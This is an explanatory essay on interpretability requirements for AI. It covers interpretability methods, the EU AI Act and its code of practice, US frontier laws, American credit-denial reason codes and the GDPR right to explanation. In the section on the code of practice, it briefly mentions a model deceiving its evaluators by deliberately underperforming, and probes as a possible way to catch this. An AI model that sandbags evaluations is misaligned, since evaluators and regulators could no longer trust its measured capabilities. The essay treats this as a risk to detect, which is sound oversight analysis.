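# Designing interpretability requirements for AI that resist box-ticking compliance

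## What an interpretability requirement is, and what box-ticking means

An interpretability requirement is a legal or supervisory duty to understand, or to show evidence about, how an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches its outputs. Interpretability is the study of how systems do this, starting from their inputs, their internal workings or both. Some of these duties are older than current AI. American lenders must give applicants reasons when they refuse credit, and bank supervisors expect banks to validate the models they rely on. Newer duties come from laws specifically about AI, above all the AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024.

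These duties respond to the fact that nobody writes the rules a modern neural network uses to turn an input into an output. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the data. As the network runs, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. A person can read every weight and activation and still not know why the network turned down one applicant and accepted another.

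A legislature can write a one-sentence duty to explain an AI system, but a firm may find it very hard to comply in substance. Complying on paper is much easier. Box-ticking compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement without producing the understanding or safety that its drafters wanted. How well a requirement can resist box-ticking depends a good deal on what kinds of evidence exist.

### The main kinds of interpretability evidence

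Input attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. Some methods alter or remove one input at a time and measure how much the output changes; others calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. The scores are a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. Attribution can expose a model that relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. But it does not show how the model uses an input, so a high score for an applicant's postcode could mean that the model treats it as a sign of local wages or as a stand-in for race. Two attribution methods can also rank the same inputs differently because they define contribution differently.

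A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations. To test whether a language model represents a statement as false, a researcher collects true and false statements, records the activations for each, and fits a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two groups. If the sum also separates statements that the researcher held back, then the information is present at that point in the network, though the model may not use it. A probe also finds only the property its builder chose, and one trained on staged lies may miss other kinds of lies.

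Sparse autoencoders remove the need to choose the property beforehand. Such a network rewrites a list of activations, *h*, as a few active "features" from a large dictionary, *f*, and then rebuilds an approximate copy, *ĥ*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*f*|

where the left-hand term penalises a poor copy, the right-hand term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. People, or other models, then inspect the texts that activate a feature and give it a label. The label is a hypothesis, and nothing guarantees that the dictionary matches the units in which the network really computes. Whatever the copy leaves out, the reconstruction error, has no label at all, so an analyst could miss a dangerous computation there without any warning.

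Circuit tracing follows a computation through the network. In one common form, researchers replace parts of the model with features like those of a sparse autoencoder and draw a graph of which features drove which others, usually for a single prompt. They can test the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph implies. This test gives causal evidence about the inside of the network, which a probe alone cannot give. But a graph made for one prompt may not describe how the model processes other prompts.

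*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes several limits on what a regulator can expect from these methods. Interpretability has no agreed standards and no clear signal of success, whereas new methods elsewhere in machine learning have to beat older ones on an established benchmark. The paper cites one benchmark on which plain prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a language model. Many studies of a model's internals examine how it predicts a single next word or word fragment, although real use involves long outputs. Their findings can also be of little use to a developer, for example that two layers interact. Most methods also need direct access to weights and activations, which outsiders do not have for the proprietary models that cause the most concern.

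This is a position paper, but its authors work in the field and have little reason to disparage it. They also list successes, including methods for editing facts inside a model and Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of its model Claude. On this evidence, a regulator can ask for interpretability findings but cannot treat a method's name as a sign of quality.

### The five elements of a requirement

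Anyone drafting an interpretability requirement has to decide who must comply, what they must show, what counts as evidence, who checks, and what happens if the requirement isn't met.

Whom a requirement binds matters because a company that buys an AI system usually cannot inspect its weights, while the developer can. The firm may have to show that a specific proposition is true ("the system does not use pregnancy as a factor in ranking applicants") or that the system has some quality ("the system is explainable"), and only the specific proposition can turn out false. The evidence may be a written description, an attribution chart, or the result of a test with known error rates. The firm itself, an auditor it pays, or a public body with its own technical staff may check the evidence. Failure may lead to a fine, withdrawal of the product, or a request for a better document.

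One weak element of a requirement can undermine the strong ones. For example, a heavy fine has little effect if no evidence could reveal a breach.

### Box-ticking and symbolic compliance

Suppose a law requires sellers of hiring software to make their systems "appropriately explainable", and a firm sells a model that ranks job applicants. The model was trained on past hiring decisions, and it marks down anyone with an employment gap of six to twelve months, which harms many women who took maternity leave. The firm files a forty-page report containing a description of a well-known attribution method, a bar chart of the ten inputs with the highest average scores, where "employment history" ranks third, and the conclusion that the model relies on factors relevant to the job. A senior manager signs it. Every sentence in the report is defensible, and the firm has complied with the law.

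Nobody who reads the report can tell whether the model has the fault, because the firm would have filed the same forty pages for a model without it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds of a fault after reading = odds before × P(report | fault) / P(report | no fault)

For the firm's report the fraction equals 1, so a regulator who believed beforehand that one such model in ten has a serious fault should believe the same afterwards. Suppose the law had instead prescribed a test that flags 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. A clean result would lower the regulator's estimate from 10% to about 2.4%, and an adverse result would raise it to about 47%. The test in this example would not be difficult, since it only requires adding a gap to some applicants' employment dates and seeing whether they fall in the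 ranking.

Orgad and colleagues propose a related standard for interpretability research. They call such work actionable only if it informs decisions that people would not otherwise have made. The invented report would not meet this standard because it would not change anyone's decision.

*Working Law* (2016) draws together the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to the civil rights legislation of the 1960s, which banned discrimination at work but left vague what employers had to do about it. Employers created visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these changed how firms treated people, and others were largely symbolic. Over time judges came to accept the existence of a structure as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether it worked, so the employers' own idea of compliance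 became part of the law. Symbolic compliance of this kind requires a vague duty and a checker who accepts visible structures as proof, but it does not require bad faith. It is uncertain whether AI law will follow the same course, since Edelman's evidence comes from employment disputes and courts have barely begun to apply AI statutes, but both conditions could easily recur.

Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warned that AI regulation could become a "vacuous 'box-ticking' exercise" in which legal thresholds displace scientific standards. They argue that European and American policy treats explainability as a central deliverable, even though people use the word interchangeably in several senses and none of the many competing methods is clearly better than the rest. Even the best methods often yield wrong, misleading or incomplete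 explanations, and each has failure modes that call for continuous evaluation in the particular application. A firm can therefore comply by choosing a method and producing an explanation, which gives the regulator a false sense of security.

This argument rests on legal texts and technical limits, not on a study of what firms have filed. Two of the instruments Chung and colleagues analysed, President Biden's executive order on AI and the proposed AI Liability Directive, have since lapsed, but the reasoning does not depend on either. The argument is weaker on the remedy. Chung and colleagues want governments to legislate clearly and with technical realities in mind, but a clear law has to set definite requirements, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubted in 2025 that anyone yet knew what such a law should require of companies.

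### What AI laws require at the end of 2026

Neither the AI Act nor the transparency laws of California and New York appear to require anyone to analyse a model's activations or weights. These are the first laws one would check for such a rule, though another jurisdiction or sector may have one.

The nearest thing to a general interpretability duty is Article 13 of the AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, a category that includes AI in employment, education and law enforcement as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, obliges providers to make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the system. (Individuals whom a decision affects have a separate right to an explanation under Article 86.)

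The provider must also supply instructions for use, and the rules for these are stricter on accuracy than on explanation. The instructions must state the level of accuracy users can expect and the metrics used to measure it. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to its output, but they need not give a metric for it. Read literally, the rule could let a provider leave out this description if its system has no such capability. Recital 72, reproduced on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, sets the higher aim that deployers should be able to understand how the system works, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves.

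Article 13 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU's "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The legislators said the technical standards and the national bodies for assessing conformity were running late. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the seller of the hiring model in the example above launched it in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design, the model might never have to satisfy Article 13.

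Other articles of the Act, which already apply, cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers of these models should comply, and a code of practice is meant to fill the gap. Providers may follow the code or demonstrate compliance by other appropriate means (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations, and the examples of suitable methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of how far a model helps people do harm. All the examples examine behaviour, and none is an interpretability method.

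The code does cover model internals, but only in minor provisions. Evaluation teams must receive access to activations and gradients "as appropriate". Signatories must consider lack of explainability among the sources of systemic risk, though a sentence in a risk assessment might satisfy this. The requirements for behavioural evidence are much firmer. The report to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The words "state-of-the-art" could still make interpretability a requirement later. For instance, signatories must minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators by deliberately underperforming. If probes became the best available way to catch this, the code would arguably require them without any amendment.

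The American state laws concern "frontier" developers, who train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new state office will check compliance. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

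New York's statute is specific about whom it binds, who checks compliance and the penalties for failure, but much looser about what a developer must show. Under section 1421 of New York's General Business Law, as Public.Law reproduces it, the published framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles matters such as risk thresholds and mitigations. This is a management-based rule, one that requires a firm to plan, document and review its own handling of a risk. A developer could leave interpretability out of its framework. If it included an interpretability programme, it would have to carry it out, because the statute requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate would have the state office set minimum standards for these frameworks by July 2028.

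## Reason codes in American credit denials

American lenders have had to explain refusals for about fifty years, under what is probably the oldest explanation requirement that applies to statistical models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and amendments in 1976 gave refused applicants a right to a statement of specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B and an official commentary on it.

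The duty to give reasons also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) cites court rulings and a Senate report for the duty's two main purposes. A lender that knows it must give reasons should be less inclined to discriminate, and an applicant who learns the reasons can improve their finances or correct a mistake in the lender's information.

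### From score to notice

Many lenders use a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about an applicant. Someone who uses a fifth of their available credit might earn 45 points, and someone who uses nearly all of it might earn 15. The lender adds up the points and refuses anyone whose total falls below a pass mark. It must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the information it normally needs.

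To produce the reasons, the lender's software ranks the factors by how much each one hurt the applicant, then looks up a standard phrase, called a reason code, for each of the top few. One example is "length of employment". Regulation B's sample forms have a checklist of 23 reasons and a space for one more, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them.

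Most notices give no more than four reasons, but four is a guideline. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the official commentary on notices, says that a lender must disclose the principal reasons, however many there are, but that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scorecard but a loan officer refuses the loan, the notice must give the officer's reasons.

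Notices often carry a second list that is easily confused with the first. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. These factors explain the score but may not explain the lender's decision, so disclosing them does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Under the commentary, the factors a lender names must be ones it "actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even one whose connection with repaying a loan is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. But it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant therefore learns which factors mattered, but may not learn in which direction, by how much, or what change would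 have been enough for approval.

### Two permitted methods, two different letters

How much a factor "hurt" an applicant depends on whom the lender compares them with. The commentary approves identifying the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either people who only just passed or everyone who applied. The table shows both comparisons for an invented applicant, on a scorecard with three factors and a pass mark of 95.

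| | Credit use | Length of credit history | Past arrears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Average of those who just passed | 38 | 25 | 36 | 99 |
| Shortfall against them | 18 | 15 | 6 | 39 |
| Average of all applicants | 36 | 14 | 50 | 100 |
| Shortfall against them | 16 | 4 | 20 | 40 |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, the main reason for denial is credit use, followed by length of credit history. If it compares them with all applicants, the main reason is past arrears, followed by credit use. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore send either of two letters about the same decision by the same model. One would in effect advise the applicant to pay down their cards and wait, and the other to pay down their cards and stop missing payments.

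Both calculations are correct. They produce different reasons because people who only just pass tend to have some arrears themselves, so the applicant's arrears look ordinary beside theirs. But the two letters are not equally useful. If the applicant raised their scores for credit use and length of history to the average of those who just passed, the total would be 93 and the lender would refuse again. Raising the scores for arrears and credit use to the average of all applicants would give 96, a pass. With other numbers, the comparison with those who just passed could produce the more useful letter, and neither method checks whether fixing the stated reasons would be enough to pass.

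A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method. The commentary gives no measure of similarity. Because the two approved methods can disagree, a new method could match one and contradict the other. A lender can therefore choose whichever method produces the more convenient denial letter.

### What machine-learning models change

On a scorecard, an answer earns the same number of points whatever the applicant's other answers are, so the lender can calculate the shortfall on each factor by subtraction. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others. High credit use might barely matter for someone with a long, clean record but matter a great deal for someone who missed a payment last month. The lender then needs a way to divide the result among inputs whose effects depend on each other.

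A popular answer comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In credit, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the model's prediction for this applicant and its average prediction for a reference group. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

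where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have values from the reference group. In words, the calculation reveals the applicant's details one at a time, records how far the prediction moves when *i* appears, and averages this over every possible order.

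Suppose a model with two inputs predicts a 10% chance of default for the average member of the reference group. The prediction is 14% with only the applicant's credit use filled in, 16% with only their arrears, and 30% with both. Credit use adds 4 points if it is filled in first and 14 if second, an average of 9. Arrears add 6 or 16, an average of 11. The two averages sum to 20, the gap between 10% and 30%, and arrears become the main reason because their average is larger.

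With Shapley values, the choice of letter still depends on the reference group. On a scorecard, in the common version of the method, each factor's value is the applicant's points minus the reference group's average. In the earlier example, the values are −18, −15 and −6 if the reference group is applicants who just passed, and −16, −4 and −20 if it is all applicants. The same disagreement remains, but the reference group is now chosen in a software setting that the applicant never sees.

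A machine-learning model may also contain a dozen variables that all measure credit use in slightly different ways. Each might be assigned a small share of the denial, and none might reach the top four reasons, even though credit use as a whole was the main reason. The lender can add the shares together, but someone has to decide which variables belong together and which phrase describes them. Calculating the shares exactly also takes much more computation as inputs are added, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each one and passes a billion at thirty. Fast exact algorithms exist for models built from decision trees, but software for other models usually estimates the shares from a sample.

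*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the non-profit research group FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University, evaluated tools that explain the predictions of credit models. Seven companies applied their own tools to models that predict default, ranging from simple regressions to more complex machine-learning systems, and the study also covered open-source tools. It examined whether the factors a tool named really drove the model's predictions, whether different tools agreed, and whether the results would be usable for legal purposes such as refusal notices. Some tools reliably identified the important factors, even for complex models, but quality varied and no single tool did best at everything.

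This counts against the claim that nobody can explain a complex credit model well enough to comply. It doesn't show that the notices lenders send are accurate, since the companies knew researchers were testing them and a lender may choose or configure a tool badly. A lender would have to test the tool on its own model to establish accuracy.

### The CFPB circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB addressed complex credit models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The 2022 circular made no exception for lenders whose models are too opaque to yield accurate reasons. A lender could not defend a noncompliant notice by saying that it did not understand its own model, and it could not use a complex model that made accurate reasons impossible. A footnote added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders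 must be able to validate the approximation. Banks already had to validate their models under supervisory guidance, but the footnote extended validation to the explanations.

The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the checklist on the sample forms. If none of the listed reasons was the real one, the lender could not just tick the closest, but had to alter the form or write the real reason in the open space. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that profession mattered only as a sign of future income. If a lender cut a customer's limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The Federal Trade Commission, another federal regulator, had alleged a similar practice in 2008, when it said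 the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

This directly targets the ticking of boxes on a form. But the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB gave three reasons: it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it saw no strong interest in keeping non-binding guidance. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

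The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, stresses in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice does not question the content of any of the documents. That is slightly overstated, because the notice alleges that much of the guidance went beyond the law and criticises an advisory opinion about fees as an example. But it does not specifically object to either circular on credit notices.

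The withdrawal did not change the legal duty. The circulars had imposed no requirements of their own and mostly restated the statute, the regulation or the commentary. The rule that reasons must describe the factors actually scored still stands. A court could still conclude that an opaque model is no excuse, since the Act has no exception for complicated models. But lenders no longer have a plain official warning to that effect, or any statement that they must validate post-hoc explanations, and the commentary on notices contains no equivalent. In May 2026 National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reported a new "Circular 2026-03" on complex models, but its description matches the 2022 circular so closely that the number may be a mistake.

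The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, in a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the end of "disparate impact" liability under the regulation among the core changes, but no change to the notice requirements. Under that doctrine, a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking factor that shut out a protected group, even unintentionally. The new commentary covers such factors only where a lender designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people.

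This weakens the notices indirectly. If a refusal letter shows that a lender marks people down for where they shop, and the practice mostly harms one ethnic group, the applicant now has much weaker grounds for a complaint under the regulation unless they can show that the lender intended to discriminate. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in federal court, and the plaintiffs include SolasAI, a company that sells software for detecting discrimination in models.

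A second rule limits what regulators can learn from denial reasons in bulk. The CFPB had planned to make lenders report why they refused small businesses credit, but in May 2026 it dropped denial reasons from the required data, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. Each letter gives only one applicant's reasons, so it would take a large collection of them to show that a lender gives almost everyone the same vague reason.

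From January 2027, by contrast, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions about customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This could expose a mistake that a list of four reasons left out. It could also give people hundreds of data points with little indication of which ones mattered.

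### Whether the notices help

There is little direct evidence that the notices help applicants. No large trial appears to have compared people who received specific reasons with people who received vague ones. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) describes a related experiment on more than 400,000 Americans with student loans. Some received emails reminding them that they could look up their FICO score, a widely used credit score. They later missed fewer payments, and their scores rose slightly. The result suggests that credit information can change behaviour, but these people already had loans and received repeated reminders, while a refused applicant gets one letter.

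The case for notices as a way to catch mistakes is stronger, because mistakes are common enough to matter. A 2012 Federal Trade Commission report to Congress found that about 5% of consumers had credit report errors that could lead them to pay more for products such as car loans. Someone who has never missed a payment and reads "delinquent past or present credit obligations" knows that something is wrong. The notice can reveal the mistake even if the lender's ranking method is crude, as long as the false entry makes the list.

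The deterrent effect is harder to measure. Judges and senators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. That is plausible, but discrimination that was prevented leaves no record. The duty does give lenders a practical reason to keep some inputs out of their models, since a lender that uses a customer's visits to pawn shops has to be ready to name them in a denial letter.

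Unlike the forty-page report in the earlier hiring example, a reason code is a claim about one decision, and it can be false. An applicant who proves a violation can recover actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and a group of applicants can sue together. But applicants cannot see the model, so they can rarely tell a false reason from a true but surprising one. Someone with access to the model could easily test the reasons on a sample of refused applicants by improving the factors named in each letter and measuring whether the scores rise more than when other factors improve by a comparable amount. Regulation B does not require lenders to run such a test or to report how often their reasons fail it.

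## The right to explanation in European data protection law

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. The closest European duty covers many more kinds of decision, but lawyers disagreed for years about whether it existed. It comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Four of its articles are relevant, but only a recital, which is not binding, mentions a right to an explanation.

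Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as when a website automatically turns down a credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

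Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to notify people when collecting or obtaining their data. If an organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, the notice must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request. Recital 71 repeats the safeguards in Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". "The logic involved" could mean how a system works in general or why it reached a decision about a particular person.

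### The 2017 dispute

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR does not create a right to an explanation of a specific automated decision. They distinguished this kind of explanation, which might cover how a system weighed one applicant's data, from an explanation of how the system functions, such as the kinds of data it considers. An organisation can explain a decision only after making it, so notices under Articles 13 and 14, which go out before any decision, can only describe the system.

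Articles 15 and 22 were the remaining possible sources of a right to explanation. Article 22 lists its safeguards without mentioning an explanation, and the drafting history suggests this was deliberate. The European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final version put it in a non-binding recital. Wachter and colleagues accepted that Article 15 gave people a right to a general account of the system, which they called a "right to be informed". They also thought it unfair to fine a company for breaching a duty that the law never clearly stated.

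Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. They also argued against separating explanations of systems from explanations of decisions. Most machine-learning models give the same output for the same input, so a complete description of the model, together with the applicant's data, also explains the decision.

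This is true of a complete description, but neither side thought the GDPR required one. A partial description can be accurate about the system but useless to the applicant, like the chart of average scores in the earlier hiring example. Their stronger argument was that information is meaningful if it enables a person to do something, such as contest a decision or work out whether they have a discrimination claim. A general description will often not meet that standard.

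The national data protection authorities initially leaned towards the narrower view. Their joint guidelines, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) quotes, described the duty as covering the envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". The authorities suggested telling people which categories of data an organisation uses, why these are relevant and how it builds its profiles, all of which the organisation could write once and send to everybody.

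### SCHUFA and the meaning of "decision"

Even a generous reading of Article 15 would not help much if the company that held the explanation had made no decision. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

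In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the loan applicant, OQ, could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the credit agency would have had no duty to explain the score and the bank would not have known how the agency calculated it.

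Under the ruling, two companies can less easily avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. But the ruling sets no threshold for "strongly", so a lender that treats the score as one consideration among several may still fall outside Article 22. A company could also add a human reviewer and claim that the decision is no longer solely automated. The authorities' draft guidelines, as Selbst and Powles quote them, rule out "a token gesture" and call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome. An authority could test whether reviewers meet this standard by counting how often they depart from the score.

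### Dun & Bradstreet and the €10 phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused CK a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and it went to court, claiming that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more.

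In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had not given CK enough information to understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough.

CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert listed the data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The court also noticed that the information CK had received, including a score,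 showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led the phone company to refuse her, so the agency's explanation was apparently false.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what information counts as "meaningful" and whether the recipient must be able to check it. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" under Article 15, covering both how the automated process works and its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and the complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. American regulators took a similar position on complexity in guidance they later withdrew. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025),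 notes that other courts in the EU must follow the CJEU's interpretation.

The CJEU's ruling is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, and like them the court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest decisions. Wachter and colleagues had accepted that courts might later establish a right to explanation, although they were writing about Article 22. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided over the GDPR's text, but for decisions under Article 22 the ruling largely settles the question in practice.

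The ruling does much less to help people check the explanations they receive. It confirms that people can verify their personal data, and it requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the actual result differed from the one it gave CK. But it does not give her the other customers' scores that the expert wanted, or any other way to test whether an explanation matches the model.

The CJEU requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The court also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that sends a vague but fluent letter instead of claiming secrecy may avoid this review unless the recipient complains or the authority investigates.

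### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU suggested one form an explanation could take. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been accepted if your income had been €2,700 a month". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposed this approach for automated decisions under the GDPR. A program typically searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision:

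minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = accept

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is an altered version of it, f is the model, and d measures how far apart the two versions are.

Suppose a phone company gives every applicant 20 points, plus 1 for each €100 of monthly income, 3 for each year at their current address, and 12 if they are 30 or older. It accepts anyone with at least 50. A 24-year-old applicant who earns €1,500 and moved in a year ago gets 20 + 15 + 3 = 38, which is 12 short. There are three true explanations for her rejection: she would have passed with an income of €2,700, with five years at her address, or if she had been 30.

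Which explanation she receives depends on how the company defines distance. One option is to divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that factor. If that is €800 for income, two years for time at an address and ten years for age, the changes measure 1.5, 2 and 0.6, and the program picks age because it has the smallest value. But a developer may well exclude age, for the sensible reason that nobody can act on advice to be older. The letter then mentions income, and the applicant, who is 24, never learns that she would have got the contract if she were older. She would need that fact for an age discrimination claim.

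The letter also leaves out almost everything else about the model, so a company that simply refused everybody who earned less than €2,700 could send an identical one. The advice holds only if nothing else changes. If the applicant moved house to take a job paying €2,700, she would lose the 3 points for her address and be refused again with 47.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that post-hoc explanations fail when the interests of the company and the recipient conflict. Counterfactuals are open to this problem because the company can choose which true one to give. Still, a counterfactual is a definite claim about one person's case, and anyone with access to the model can test it, for example by changing the applicant's income and running the application again. It also tells the applicant what would have been enough for approval, which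 an American reason code does not. An authority could limit the company's choice by requiring several counterfactuals, including one for age, but the CJEU did not require this.

### Article 86 and the proposed changes to Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to explanation, for people affected by the high-risk uses that the Act lists. It entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

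Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. The accompanying recital, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, which could include those of a recruiter who usually follows an AI ranking. *Recital 171* also limits the new right to cases where EU law does not already provide one, so the right will probably be used mainly for decisions that people and AI systems make together. The start date is uncertain because the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules. Although Article 86 is in a separate chapter, it would be difficult to enforce before the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

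Article 86 also puts the duty on the deployer, which may not have built the system. In SCHUFA, a bank could not explain a score because another company had calculated it. A firm that buys hiring software is in much the same position, because it has to rely on whatever its supplier discloses under the loosely worded Article 13 of the Act.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, companies could automate a decision that met the article's conditions even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would also affect explanations, because Article 15 defines the automated decisions it covers by reference to Article 22.

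Member states appear to have resisted the change to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of their first compromise text left it out. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), neither the Council, which represents the member states, nor the Parliament had finished its work by mid-July 2026. Until they agree on a final text, Article 22 stands as the CJEU has interpreted it.

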